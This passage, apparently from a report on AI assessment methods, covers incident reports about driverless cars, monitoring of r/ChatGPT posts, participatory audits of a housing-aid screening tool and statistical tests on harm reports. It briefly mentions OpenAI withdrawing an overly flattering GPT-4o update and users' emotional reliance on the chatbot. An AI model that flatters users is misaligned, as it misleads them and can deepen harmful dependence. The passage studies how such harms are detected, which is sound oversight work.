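Even this form would probably not have covered the incident in the first report. The DMV counts a stoppage only if the car cannot continue and a person has to retrieve it or drive it away, on the spot or remotely. The Cruise car beside the rubbish truck was briefly in the way and apparently needed neither. Regulators who want to know about such cases still have to ask firefighters.

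Police can now issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The law firm Covington (2026) dates this power from 1 July 2026, while the Assembly's paper dates it from 1 January. The notice goes to the manufacturer, which has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV. The rules specify no penalty, and police need not send the DMV a copy, so the DMV relies on manufacturers to forward complaints against themselves.

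A power cut on 20 December 2025 showed how company data and local reports can complement each other. With traffic signals out, Waymo's fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times and were once kept on hold for 53 minutes. The city could not have counted the stops, but SFMTA told the CPUC of three events that directly affected the fire department's response. A list of the stops alone would not have identified those events.

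Emergency crews were still reporting blocked routes and delays under the new rules in July 2026, and a member of the city's governing board proposed fines, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). In November the DMV ordered Waymo off the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that the company linked the stoppage to encounters with construction zones. San Francisco had told the CPUC in 2023 that Waymo cars were driving into areas where city crews were working. That warning was about city streets rather than freeways, so it may not concern the same fault, but it was a good reason to test for it.

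Waymo's cars may still be safer than human drivers overall. In *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, an account of a CNN investigation, Maxwell (2026) notes that Waymo's data show the cars are much less likely to cause crashes with serious injuries. A safety assessment has to consider stuck ambulances as well as crash rates, because having fewer crashes does not help the people who need those ambulances.

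### Warnings in three years of ChatGPT posts

Unlike the firefighters, users of a consumer product usually have no form to fill in and no chain of command to send it to, but many write about the product online. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, examined whether such posts could have given early warning of a harm that nobody was measuring. They collected 137,154 posts from the ChatGPT forum on Reddit, written by 89,346 people between December 2022 and November 2025.

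Software sorted the posts by topic without being given the topics in advance. It turned each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, then found recurring patterns in those numbers. A language model described each pattern, for example as "using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy". The researchers then tracked each topic's share of posts over time.

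Two topics began to appear in a larger share of posts around 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released its GPT-4o model. Posts about attachment to the chatbot or companionship with it rose from 0.6% of the total in January 2023 to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Posts about therapy and emotional support rose from 0.7% to 3.0% by November 2025. The two groups of posts overlapped little. Dai and colleagues do not claim to have proved that GPT-4o caused the increases, because OpenAI changed other features around the same time.

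To see whether anyone could have spotted this as it happened, they designed a monitoring method called PuLSE and ran it through the old posts in date order. The method makes two checks as new posts arrive:

1. It checks whether the current set of topics still describes the posts well. If the error grows by more than a set margin, here 5%, the software learns a new set. This happened three times in the three years.
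2. It checks whether any topic that staff have chosen to watch is becoming more common. If *p*₀ is the topic's past share of posts and *p* is its share now, the method starts by assuming that *p* ≤ 1.05 × *p*₀. It raises an alert once the new posts make that assumption too unlikely.

Someone who repeats an ordinary statistical test every day will eventually get a false alarm. PuLSE uses tests designed for continuous checking, which cap the chance of ever raising a false alarm across all the watched topics, in this case at 10%. A team watching five topics could allow a 2% chance of a false alarm for each.

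The earliest alert, for the therapy topic, came on 29 October 2024. That was more than five months after the rise began, but six months before OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o following a public outcry.

The result is promising, but the researchers chose the therapy topic by hand, already knowing that it would matter. The topics the software had learned by March 2023 produced no alert because they captured therapy posts too poorly. An alert also shows only that people are writing more about something. About 20% of the posts on therapy alone were stories of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts, so a safety team would still have had to find out whether anyone was being harmed.

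The alert was early only relative to what was public, and some of this was public already. OpenAI had discussed emotional reliance in its safety document for GPT-4o in August 2024, and The Washington Post published an article on AI therapy four days before the alert. Nobody outside OpenAI can say what the company knew internally, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August 2025 that it had been tracking such use closely "for the past year or so". If that is accurate, OpenAI was already tracking such use when the alert would have sounded. The method more clearly benefits regulators and researchers, who cannot see the company's data.

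People who post on Reddit are also a poor sample of ChatGPT's users. They are more likely to be young, male, white and well educated, and they post about what strikes them as new or upsetting. Their posts are a poor guide to how common a problem is, but they can still show what people care about. In the week after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, emotional engagement came up in at least 406 of the 1,332 posts complaining about the change, or 30%. OpenAI's own researchers had classed only 1.9% of messages as companionship or social and emotional matters. The two percentages measure different things, but a team that looked only at the share of messages could easily have misjudged how users would react.

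### Ordinary users as auditors

Besides collecting the reports and posts that happen to arrive, an assessor can ask ordinary users to look for faults, then compare their findings with those of specialists. Lam, Gordon and colleagues did this in *End-User Audits* (2022) with a widely used model that rates how toxic online comments are. Seventeen people without technical training each rated a small set of comments. Software used each person's ratings to predict how they would judge many more, and pointed out where the model was likely to disagree with them.

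The participants found problems that formal audits had already identified and some that had received less attention. For example, the model often missed hateful remarks that contained no obviously abusive words, and it wrongly flagged slurs that had been reclaimed by the groups they once targeted. People who have heard such language used about them, or who use it among friends, are well placed to notice both kinds of error.

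This is better evidence than a collection of complaints, because the earlier audits provide a standard for comparison. But 17 people are too few to show how often users would succeed, and no group of experts examined the same comments for the same length of time. The participants also depended on specially built software, so a city that only gave applicants a login and asked them to find faults should expect weaker results.

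### What affected people cannot see

Bystanders cannot see some hazards. In October 2021 a test car from another company, Pony.ai, hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. Investigators found that tiny rounding errors had caused a diagnostic check to give a false result, indicating that the car had lost track of its location. The driving system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. A bystander could have reported the crash, but only someone with access to the code and logs could have found the cause. The same is true of most security flaws. In the housing office, an applicant whom the tool wrongly refuses sees only her own letter. She cannot tell whether the software made the mistake, or whether people like her receive such letters more often than others do.

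People who see only the failures also cannot compare systems. San Francisco told the CPUC that most of the incidents it had documented did not involve Waymo, but the city could not say whether Waymo drove better than Cruise or just drove less. Statistical tests on harm reports can help compare systems, but only if someone supplies the number of people exposed or miles driven.

The city's estimate of Waymo's crash rate shows how badly a small sample can mislead. Its analysis suggested that Waymo's cars had a higher rate of injury collisions than average human drivers. The CPUC replied that this appeared to rest on two collisions in about 1.9 million miles. That is roughly 105 per 100 million miles, but with only two collisions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 380. In one collision, another driver hit a Waymo car from behind while it was waiting at a red arrow. In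 the other, Waymo said its car had touched nobody.

The city also cited four injury collisions to dispute the statement that driverless Waymo cars had injured no one, but all four cars had a safety driver on board. These errors do not discredit the fire department's reports, which came from different people describing what they had seen. Given the errors, though, it seems better to ask firefighters what happened at the scene and have a statistician calculate the crash rate.

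Nobody knows how many of the incident reports were mistaken. The city complained that the CPUC had not investigated the almost 600 street incidents. When the companies reviewed a sample of incidents, both acknowledged errors by their remote advisers, which supports some of the reports. Other reports may be unfair to the technology, since activists in 2023 were immobilising cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. A passer-by who arrived after the activists had left would have seen only a stalled car. Checking even 50 reports against the vehicles' logs would have given a rough error rate and answered the city better than calling the reports anecdotes.

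The most useful experiment would have two teams assess the same system and give only one of them reports from affected people. Neither San Francisco nor the Dutch city whose welfare software de Troya and colleagues analysed had such a second assessment. The Reddit study shows what a monitor could have detected, but it didn't test whether a safety team would have acted on it. The housing office could run a simpler version. The project team could write and date its list of hazards before reading anything from applicants, interpreters or advice workers, then record each hazard that their reports added. After a year of operation, the city could check how many of the added hazards had led to wrongful refusals, and how many wrongful refusals came from hazards on neither list.

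## Choosing whom to ask and gathering their views before launch

A project team that writes its own list of hazards, as the housing office could, can use it to decide whom to ask. The team notes beside each hazard who would be harmed and who would notice the harm first. It then chooses the stage of the project at which to consult people, decides who will speak for each group, picks a method, prepares the participants, holds the sessions and analyses the results.

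Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit*, released in May 2026, turns most of this work into forms that a city employee can fill in. It supplies an outreach plan, invitation emails, slides with scripts, consent forms, and templates for analysing and reporting the results. The research institute wrote it with the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies, after 18 months of trials. In one pilot listed by Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, community organisations helped to assess a city's trial of object-detection software.

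The toolkit assumes that an agency without a large technical team can still assess a system by talking to the people the system is most likely to affect. This is a reasonable way to find hazards, but the toolkit does not claim to measure the size of a system's effects. The housing office would still have to test its tool to learn the error rate.

### Listing the groups and choosing the stage

The toolkit's outreach plan starts with organisations to contact, so the team first needs a list of affected groups. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) describes a good way to produce one. The British research institute designed the assessment for developers who want to use medical scans from the National Health Service (NHS). Before any outsider sees the project, the developers spend three to five hours on a questionnaire. They describe the best and worst cases, who could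 be harmed, and the external conditions the software depends on, such as a stable internet connection. They also judge how important and urgent each harm is, and how hard it would be to detect or put right.

The question about detection is particularly useful because outside help matters most for harms that the team would not notice. In the housing office, one such harm is the tool misreading a payslip. The people to ask about it are applicants with foreign employers, the interpreters who sit with them, the advice workers who handle their appeals and the landlords who wait for the rent.

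The toolkit divides a project into six phases and recommends starting as early as possible. The last column of the table below applies these phases to the housing-aid tool.

| Phase | Purpose of asking people then | What applicants could still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | Find out what people need | Whether the city buys a screening tool at all |
| Request for information | Work out what to ask vendors | The requirements, such as reading foreign payslips |
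| Pilot | Gather feedback and find glitches | The form and the software's settings |
| Pilot assessment | Help evaluate the pilot | Whether to extend, repair or stop |
| Deployment | Build awareness, if earlier sessions did not happen | Help for applicants and the appeals process |
| Crisis response | Hear several perspectives quickly | The repair |

Early sessions can change more, but participants have less to react to. They cannot, for example, discover that a tool misreads their payslips before the tool exists. A city that can hold two rounds should probably hold one before it writes its requirements and another during the pilot. The Ada Lovelace Institute also thinks that participants would ideally return before launch to judge whether the system should go ahead, and again once it is in use, though its own design includes only one workshop.

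Two hospital systems described by the Ada Lovelace Institute suggest that early conversations with staff can reveal problems, but not all of them. In Thailand, a tool that examined photographs of the eye for diabetic disease caused delays wherever the lighting or internet connection was poor. Its fallback was to refer the patient to a hospital, but many patients struggled to travel that far. Researchers learned about the problem by talking to clinicians, which the developers could have done before choosing the fallback. The developers of Sepsis Watch, an American early-warning system, worked closely with nurses and other staff on when the alarm should sound, and the hospital adopted it successfully. Even so, some clinicians unexpectedly had to mediate between the software and their colleagues.

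### Why the general public cannot stand in for claimants

Jessica Dai, who led the study of ChatGPT posts on Reddit, ran a workshop on public feedback in August 2026. Its participants kept returning to the question of whose feedback counts. In a write-up, *Who is the public?* (2026), Dai points out that the choice of whom to ask also determines which concerns look important. One speaker compared AI experts and users of the chatbot Claude, who are generally positive about AI, with a representative sample of Americans, who are generally negative. A company that surveyed only its users would therefore hear more favorable views than if it surveyed Americans overall.

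A representative sample also has a weakness when a system mostly affects a minority. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan tested this in three online experiments with 3,249 people, reported in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (2025). An earlier version, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024), covered the first two experiments, with 2,449 people.

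In those two experiments, participants chose between a public servant and an AI program that usually decided faster but wrongly rejected more people. For example, the program might take seven weeks instead of the usual eight but make 5% more wrongful rejections. Participants answered on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the program). The researchers randomly assigned them to answer either for themselves or as they thought the other group would. In the third experiment, participants instead chose between two AI programs that differed in speed and accuracy.

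| | US, representative sample | UK, balanced sample | US, balanced sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 | 800 |
| Share who claimed welfare | 20% | 48% | 50% |
| Questions per person | 36 | 20 | 30 |
| How claimants differed | 5.9 points less willing to use AI | 5.7 points less willing | Gave speed about half as much weight |
| Non-claimants' guesses about claimants | 6.4 points too willing | 4.2 points too willing | Overestimated the weight on speed and on accuracy |
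| Claimants' guesses about non-claimants | 4.8 points too unwilling | No clear error | Underestimated the weight on accuracy |

A gap of about six points on a 100-point scale is not large. Individuals differed much more, with a standard deviation of about 29 points on the one British question for which Dong and colleagues report it. But claimants were on average less willing at every combination of speed and accuracy in the first two experiments, and an ordinary poll would not show this. If 21% of a sample are claimants and they average 5.9 points below everyone else, the overall average is 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average and 4.7 points above the claimants'.

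Non-claimants guessed too high even when asked to imagine themselves in a claimant's position. British non-claimants did so despite being offered an extra 3 pence for each guess within five points of the claimants' average. The researchers found no credible evidence that non-claimants guessed better if they had claimed other benefits in the past, knew a current claimant or expected to claim soon. A housing official who once needed help with the rent may therefore be no better at judging the views of today's applicants than a colleague who never did.

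Dong and colleagues also argue that claimants understand non-claimants better than the reverse. The British experiment supports this, but claimants also made clear errors in the other two experiments. Non-claimants misjudged claimants in all three, so there is a case for asking claimants directly even if this argument is wrong.

The results are most relevant when a city decides how much harm to tolerate. A project team that presents shorter waits as the tool's main benefit may overestimate how much applicants value them. Telling some of the British participants that a rejected claimant could appeal to a human did not detectably change their preferences. The city should not copy an acceptable error rate from the study. Participants would trade one week of waiting for 2.4 percentage points of accuracy in the first American experiment but for 5 points in the British one, where the normal wait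 was shorter and the options were different.

All these choices were hypothetical, and all the participants came from Prolific, an online survey platform. Few people who need an interpreter are likely to use it. The study also compared claimants with ordinary members of the public, so it doesn't show how well an experienced advice worker would have predicted claimants' answers.

### Who can speak for a group

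An open call for comments is the cheapest way to reach people, but it mostly attracts those who already follow the subject. *Talking to a Brick Wall* (2025) examined a US government consultation on whether AI models should be open or closed. The roughly 300 respondents probably had a direct stake in the outcome and were not representative of the Americans who use such systems or might be affected by them. Such a group may be acceptable when an agency wants technical arguments. A notice on the housing office's website, however, would probably attract software vendors and a few campaigners, but not many applicants.

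The assessor decides who takes part in a recruited sample. Academic researchers often recruit through Prolific, where Dai notes that a typical study promises at most $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 US states. The workshop's participants were unsure how such low pay affects who signs up. A city can do better by drawing names at random from the 4,000 applicants a year who need an interpreter. But the invitation would come from the office that decides whether those people get help with their rent, so some may feel unable to refuse and others may be afraid to criticise. A separate body should send the invitations and keep the names from caseworkers.

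Under the toolkit, a city recruits through community organisations, which already have the trust of the people they serve and can advise on when and where to meet them. This approach misses anyone who belongs to no organisation, such as a recent arrival who works nights. An organisation that depends on city grants may also be reluctant to pass on harsh criticism. Using several organisations that serve different language communities reduces both problems but does not remove them.

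An ombudsman's office investigates complaints against the city, and in the Netherlands the city has to cooperate with its inquiries. This makes the office a valuable source on what goes wrong, but only for people who complained. In the study of the Dutch welfare tool, the ombudsman's staff added the least to the researchers' map of the system. They added youth support organisations and counsellors a citizen might turn to, and otherwise mostly asked questions. De Troya and colleagues attribute this limited contribution to the staff's doubts about the exercise.

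Staff from civil-society groups asked whether the city's risk assessments still applied to the version of the software in use, and what anyone did with the incident reports sent to the vendor. Municipal staff described the political side, including the city leaders who commission and approve such systems. A team that invited only one of these groups would have had a very different list of questions to investigate.

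A standing panel keeps the same people involved across many projects. In June 2026, Anna Lenhart proposed one for the US government in *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems*, published by the Federation of American Scientists. A "decision subject" is someone about whom an AI system helps make a decision, such as an applicant for a housing voucher. She modeled it on the Food and Drug Administration's Patient Representative Program, which recruits and trains patients and involves them in decisions about how to design drug trials, what the trials should measure and how to weigh a drug's risks against its benefits. The agency came to value patients' knowledge after people with AIDS campaigned for it to consider their experience.

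Lenhart suggests two pilots. In one, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, would include representatives when it purchases systems that make consequential decisions. In the other, NIST would include them in its work on standards. Purchasing is a sensible place to start because an agency can still choose another product. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that such schemes can be inaccessible, exploitative or merely cosmetic.

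Training also changes people. After three years on a panel, a former applicant will be better at questioning a vendor but may have forgotten what confused her about the form. The Ada Lovelace Institute's design partly avoids this. It calls for a paid panel of 25 to 30 patients and members of the public from usually under-represented groups, with only 8 to 12 attending each workshop so that the same people do not review every project. For the housing office, a small panel that helps with purchasing would work well alongside newcomers trying the form for the first time.

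### How many people to ask

Suppose the tool misreads the payslips of 20% of applicants who need an interpreter, and half of these misreadings end in a wrongful refusal. This would produce the 400 wrongful refusals a year in the original example. These applicants are 10% of the total, so the fault affects 2% of all applicants.

If a fault affects a share *p* of a group and the city picks *n* people from that group at random, the chance of including at least one affected person is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the fault affects 2% of all applicants, picking 72 of them gives a chance of 1 − 0.98⁷², or about 77%. If it affects 20% of applicants who need an interpreter, picking 24 of them gives a chance of 1 − 0.8²⁴, or about 99.5%. The city would need to pick about 265 people from all applicants to reach the same chance.

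These figures assume that every affected person notices the fault and mentions it. Many would not notice it, because they cannot see what the software read. If half of the affected people notice the fault and half of those mention it, only one in four reports it, and the chances of hearing about it fall sharply.

| Who the city asks | Chance of a report if every affected person speaks up | Chance if one in four does |
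|---|---|---|
| 72 applicants drawn at random | 77% | 30% |
| 24 applicants who need an interpreter | 99.5% | 71% |

The city would need 104 applicants from the second group to get back to 99.5%. Making the fault easier to notice would be cheaper. Each participant could photograph a payslip, and a member of staff could compare it with what the tool had read. Participants need to try the tool in some such way before launch anyway, because people who have never used it cannot report its faults from experience. The calculation does not apply if they only discuss the tool.

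The formula also assumes that people are sampled independently, which is unrealistic if they all come through one organisation. Suppose the tool fails only on payslips from one country. If all 24 people came from that country, they would all encounter the fault, but if they all came from another, none of them would. The city would learn more by recruiting eight people through each of three organisations.

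Concentrating on one group works less well when the team has guessed wrongly about where the fault lies. If a fault affected 5% of all applicants whatever their language, a random sample of 72 people would include at least one affected person 97.5% of the time. Most teams will need to ask some people from each group on their list and a few drawn from everyone else.

A sample this small can show that a fault exists, but it gives only a rough estimate of how common the fault is. If the tool misread the payslips of five of the 24 applicants, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 42%. If it misread none, the rate could still be as high as 12%. The city could narrow the range by running the tool on several hundred old payslips, which would not take up any applicant's time.

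### What each method produces

Methods differ in how much they ask of participants and in what the assessor has at the end.

| Method | Scale | What the assessor gets | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion sessions (Data & Society) | Two 90-minute sessions with each organisation | Hopes, concerns and questions in people's own terms | No measurements |
| Patient workshops (Ada Lovelace Institute) | 8 to 12 panellists per project | A critique of the developers' best and worst cases | The panel cannot stop the project |
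| System mapping (de Troya and colleagues) | Six participants in two three-hour workshops | A map from which an analyst can derive failures | Little about how the system affects a person's life |
| Writing fairness criteria (Luo and colleagues) | 18 people, about 95 minutes each | Tests that a computer can run | No way to settle disagreements between people |

Discussion sessions suit a team that does not yet know what to ask. Anyone can take part, and participants can reject the team's framing of the problem. The toolkit's questions encourage this by covering alternatives to the proposed system as well as its risks. For instance, applicants might say they would prefer shorter phone queues to a faster decision.

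System mapping is better at showing how a failure in one place gets past safeguards elsewhere. In the Dutch study, the researchers first mapped the welfare tool using the city's public register and printed the map on a large sheet. After a 20-minute introduction, participants spent 40 minutes alone with a worksheet of 11 questions, marking whatever was missing or unclear on the map, and then 40 minutes comparing notes. The researchers merged the six marked-up maps into one and did the safety analysis themselves.

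One hazard they derived concerned complaints. The city sends each complaint to the caseworker responsible for that case and says it does not track error metrics. Staff might therefore correct a hundred mistakes without noticing that they had the same cause, and so never ask the vendor to fix it. The Dutch tool was already in use, but a city could find the same gap in a draft procedure before launch, when it is easy to fix.

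A concern like "it should treat people like me fairly" has to become a test before engineers can check it. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people without AI training to create such tests for a model that sorted loan applicants into good and bad credit. Participants first explained in their own words what fairness meant to them. The researchers then showed them eight standard measures and gave them software for using or combining those measures or inventing new ones. If participants could not express an idea in the software, a researcher coded it on the spot. Finally, participants saw how the model scored on their tests.

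They produced 47 criteria. Fifteen used one of the standard measures, eight combined several, six measured outcomes in a new way, and 18 concerned how the model reached its decisions. One participant wanted unskilled workers with good credit to have the same chance of a good rating as people in other jobs who also had good credit. For the housing-aid tool, a similar test would be:

*P*(recommended for refusal | eligible, needs an interpreter) = *P*(recommended for refusal | eligible, needs no interpreter)

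The bar means "among people who are". Engineers can calculate both sides from test data, and participants can say how large a difference they would accept. Most of these limits in the study were between 0% and 20%.

The participants' criteria included 15 that used a standard measure, and 13 of those concerned characteristics that the law does not protect, such as type of job. One participant wanted to protect people over 65 as well as those under 25, whereas experts who test credit models usually protect only the young.

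Some of their ideas could backfire. Ten criteria required developers to leave information such as gender out of the model's training. A model can often infer such facts from other data, so removing them does not guarantee equal treatment. If the housing office stopped recording who needs an interpreter, it could no longer calculate either side of the equation above. One participant saw this problem and suggested that an organisation might still collect the information for statistical purposes.

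The study by Luo and colleagues shows that people without training can write usable tests with a researcher beside them, but not that their tests catch more real harm than an expert's would. The researchers recruited participants through a university's notices and social media, and the credit model's decisions didn't affect any of them. The study also offers no method for choosing between people's criteria when they conflict.

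In the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposed workshops, developers would present their system and its best- and worst-case scenarios to a panel of patients, who would question them and add harms that they missed. Two independent specialists, one in AI and its ethics and one in biomedical science, would help the panel judge what it hears. The developers would then revise their assessment, and a committee would decide whether they can have the data. In an earlier draft, each developer would have run its own workshop, but the institute found that small firms lacked the money and staff. One interviewee wondered why patients would want to talk to a small company. The institute also worried that developers would play down the panel's criticisms, so it gave the job of running the workshops to the NHS AI Lab, the health service's AI programme.

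It is unclear how much the NHS used this design. The NHS Transformation Directorate announced a trial as part of the process for granting access to national medical image collections, and slides from the NHS AI Lab (2022) give its start as spring 2022. The NHS does not seem to have published any results. The University of Edinburgh's *Independent evaluation highlights impact and future potential of NHS AI Lab* reports a favourable verdict on the Lab's work overall, but this is little evidence of whether patients in these workshops found anything the developers had missed. Other organisations can borrow the design for its reasoning, but they should run their own trial before relying on it.

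### Preparing people and holding the sessions

The toolkit's first session with each group is a 90-minute interactive introduction to AI. The second begins with a presentation of at least ten minutes on the system under assessment, and the group then spends an hour discussing what they hope for, expect and fear. Slides and scripts for both sessions are available in English and Spanish.

Preparation of this kind seems to give people confidence. Tech Policy Press' *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* describes a US public assembly where nearly all participants felt able by the end to tell someone what AI is and does. Feeling able to explain something is weaker evidence of understanding than explaining it correctly. For the housing office, it also matters more that applicants understand what the tool does with a payslip than that they can define AI.

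A lecture can also lead participants to repeat the organiser's ideas. After 90 minutes on bias and privacy, they will probably talk about bias and privacy. Luo and colleagues reduced this risk by asking for people's own views before explaining any standard measures, though about a third of the criteria still used one of those measures unchanged. A city could do the same by opening the first session with a request such as "Tell us about the last time you applied for help" and writing down the answers before showing any slides.

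The toolkit's list of resources is mostly about making it possible for people to come:

- an accessible public meeting space
- trained interpreters, from the city or the community organisations
- childcare and snacks
- gift cards for participants and a fee for each organisation
- a contact for later questions, which can be an online form if someone monitors it

With eight people from each of three organisations, the housing office would hold six sessions. At $30 an hour, paying 24 people for three hours each would cost $2,160, before interpreters, childcare and the organisations' fees. Luo and colleagues gave each participant a $20 voucher for about 95 minutes, or less than $13 an hour. The city should check that its payments will not count as income and reduce someone's benefits.

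The toolkit advises departments short of time to ask, before dropping anything from this list, why they cannot do it and whether they could cover it elsewhere. If the city cut childcare or interpreters, it would lose participants who are especially likely to have the problems it is looking for.

An interpreter from the community organisation is often a better choice for the session than one employed by the city, because an applicant may not want to criticise the city through a city employee. The office should interview the city's own interpreters separately, since they know a lot about applicants' difficulties. Caseworkers should also meet separately from applicants, as municipal staff and outsiders did in the Dutch mapping study. Applicants will find it hard to say that a caseworker ignored their documents if that caseworker is in the room.

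### Analysing the results

The toolkit provides a template for drawing findings from the sessions and a report form in short and full versions. It recommends that the city publish the completed report and share it with the communities that took part.

The analyst should separate facts, preferences and questions, which are easy to mix up in notes. "My wages are on two payslips" is a fact about applicants that engineers can test. "I would rather wait than have a computer decide" is a preference about what the city should tolerate, and no test can refute it. "Can I appeal?" is a question, and if many people ask it, the city's explanation has probably failed. The analyst should also record which group each entry came from, because if the summary is only "participants were concerned about accuracy", readers would miss a fault that affects one language community.

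Whoever writes the summary can distort it, even without meaning to. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's design, an NHS note-taker writes an account of each workshop on the panel's behalf, and the panellists check it. The committee that controls the data receives both this account and the developers' revised assessment, and looks for concerns that appear in only one of them. The housing office could adopt this safeguard with little effort by having each community organisation read the notes in its own language before the project team sees them.

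The team can then add any new hazards to its dated list and enter each concern in the response log. It should avoid turning the notes into percentages, because a count such as "six of 24 people worried about losing their documents" describes only the people in the room. If the facilitator raised the subject, the count may not accurately reflect even their concerns.

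## Collecting and testing reports after launch

If a fault affects one applicant in 500, a session with 24 randomly chosen applicants has about a 5% chance of including anyone affected. Once the housing-aid tool screens 40,000 applications a year, the same fault affects about 80 people a year. Some of them will notice that something went wrong, so the city needs a way to collect their complaints and check whether they form a pattern.

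### What a reporting channel needs

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) describe a reporting channel with three parts: people report specific experiences with one system, someone combines the reports over time to learn how that system behaves, and certain findings lead to action. The researchers know of no public channel for AI in mainstream use that has all three. AI incident databases mostly collect news stories about any AI system, so nobody can use them to work out how often a particular tool fails a particular group of people.

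For the housing-aid tool, the city would have to settle five questions before launch.

| Question | A workable answer | What goes wrong without one |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report? | Applicants and anyone helping them, caseworkers, landlords | The city hears only from its own staff |
| What does the form ask? | What happened, in the person's own words, plus their language and type of payslip | Staff cannot compare groups |
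| Which system is it about? | The case number, which leads to the software version and the documents it read | Staff confuse faults in the tool with slow phone lines |
| Who was exposed? | A monthly count of the applications the tool screened, by group | Nobody knows whether 40 reports is a lot |
| Who must act? | A named official who can change or pause the tool | Reports pile up unread |

Who runs the channel also matters. A vendor can examine its own logs and repair the software, but it can also ignore the findings or keep them private. An outside body is more independent, but it sees little beyond the reports and may run out of money. Mozilla, for example, used a browser extension to collect recommended YouTube videos that people regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm as a result. A city that buys its tool falls between the two.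 It cannot rewrite the software, but it decides how caseworkers use it and whether to renew the contract. It also knows who applied, so it is the natural choice to run the channel here.

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, looked at US reporting systems in health, transport and digital security to see what a reporting system for AI should copy. They recommend legally requiring developers to report, at first only for narrowly defined serious events, and taking voluntary reports from everyone else. A broad requirement would swamp the agency with trivial reports, while a purely voluntary system would miss too much. But requiring reports doesn't guarantee useful data. Medical device manufacturers already have to report problems to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), yet *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices*, which covers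 about 950 devices, found the reporting system insufficient for judging their safety.

People also need to feel safe when they report. Pilots who report a near miss to NASA's aviation safety system get some protection from penalties such as losing their licence. A caseworker who admits to approving a mistaken refusal would need similar protection, or the city would hear about such mistakes only from applicants.

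Two American systems differ mainly in whether anyone is responsible for combining the reports. The FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), and their staff look for side effects that turn up unusually often after a particular vaccine. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sends each complaint to the company concerned, which must respond. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that came from analysing these complaints together, although academics have found worrying trends in them.

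The contrast may be slightly overstated. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026), the bureau's previous leaders often cited the database as a tool for monitoring markets and supervising companies. But handling complaints one at a time is still risky, as in the Dutch city that sent each complaint to the caseworker responsible and did not track errors.

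### When a group files too many reports

Suppose that 200 applicants report a wrongful refusal in the tool's first year, and 42 of them (21%) need an interpreter. Applicants who need an interpreter make up 10% of everyone the tool screened, so they are over-represented among reports by a factor of 2.1. They may be wrongly refused more often than other applicants, or they may be more likely to report a wrongful refusal when it happens.

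Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, worked out what an assessor can conclude without knowing exactly how people decide to report. Let *s*₀ be a group's share of everyone exposed to the system, and *s* its share of reports in the long run. The assessor chooses a multiple, *β*, and for each group tests two hypotheses against each other:

H₀: *s* ≤ *β* × *s*₀

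H₁: *s* > *β* × *s*₀

The assessor flags the group once the reports provide strong enough evidence against H₀.

To infer harm from reports, the researchers define the report-to-incidence ratio as the probability that someone reports divided by the probability that someone suffers the harm. This ratio is *r*₀ for everyone exposed and *r* for the group. It includes both mistaken and true reports, so a group can have a high ratio because its members diligently report real harms or because they report things that were not harms. The relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the overall rate.

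The derivation takes three steps:

1. Over-representation is *P*(group | report) ÷ *P*(group). By Bayes' rule, this equals *P*(report | group) ÷ *P*(report), or how much more often members of the group report than people in general.
2. By definition, *P*(report | group) = *r* × *P*(harm | group), and *P*(report) = *r*₀ × *P*(harm). Dividing one by the other shows that over-representation = (*r* ÷ *r*₀) × relative risk.
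3. If over-representation is at least *β*, and *r* is at most *b* times *r*₀, then the relative risk is at least *β* ÷ *b*.

Assuming for now that 2.1 is exact, if applicants who need an interpreter file at most 1.5 times as many reports per harm as average, their relative risk is at least 2.1 ÷ 1.5 = 1.4. This means they suffer wrongful refusals at least 40% more often than applicants overall.

Suppose the tool wrongly refused 400 people that year, two for every report. The 42 reports could then mean quite different things.

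| Reports per wrongful refusal in the group | Wrongful refusals in the group | Rate among its 4,000 applicants | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (1.5 times the average) | 56 | 1.4% | 1.4 |
| 0.5 (the average) | 84 | 2.1% | 2.1 |
| 0.25 (half the average) | 168 | 4.2% | 4.2 |

The city cannot determine from the reports alone which row is right. It has to choose *b* from other evidence, or at least state its assumption openly so that others can challenge it. If the city would not tolerate any group having a risk 20% above average, and it thinks *b* could be as high as 1.5, it should test for *β* = 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8.

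The groups can also be based on something other than demographics. The researchers suggest testing batches of a medicine to find a badly manufactured one. The housing office could likewise compare software versions, or photographed payslips with scanned ones, provided it knows how many cases the tool has processed in each group.

### Allowing for luck

The figure of 2.1 describes the reports that happened to arrive. If the group's long-run share were only 17%, the city would still receive 42 or more of 200 reports from it about one time in twelve. The city should therefore replace 2.1 in the calculation with a lower bound, the smallest over-representation reasonably compatible with the reports.

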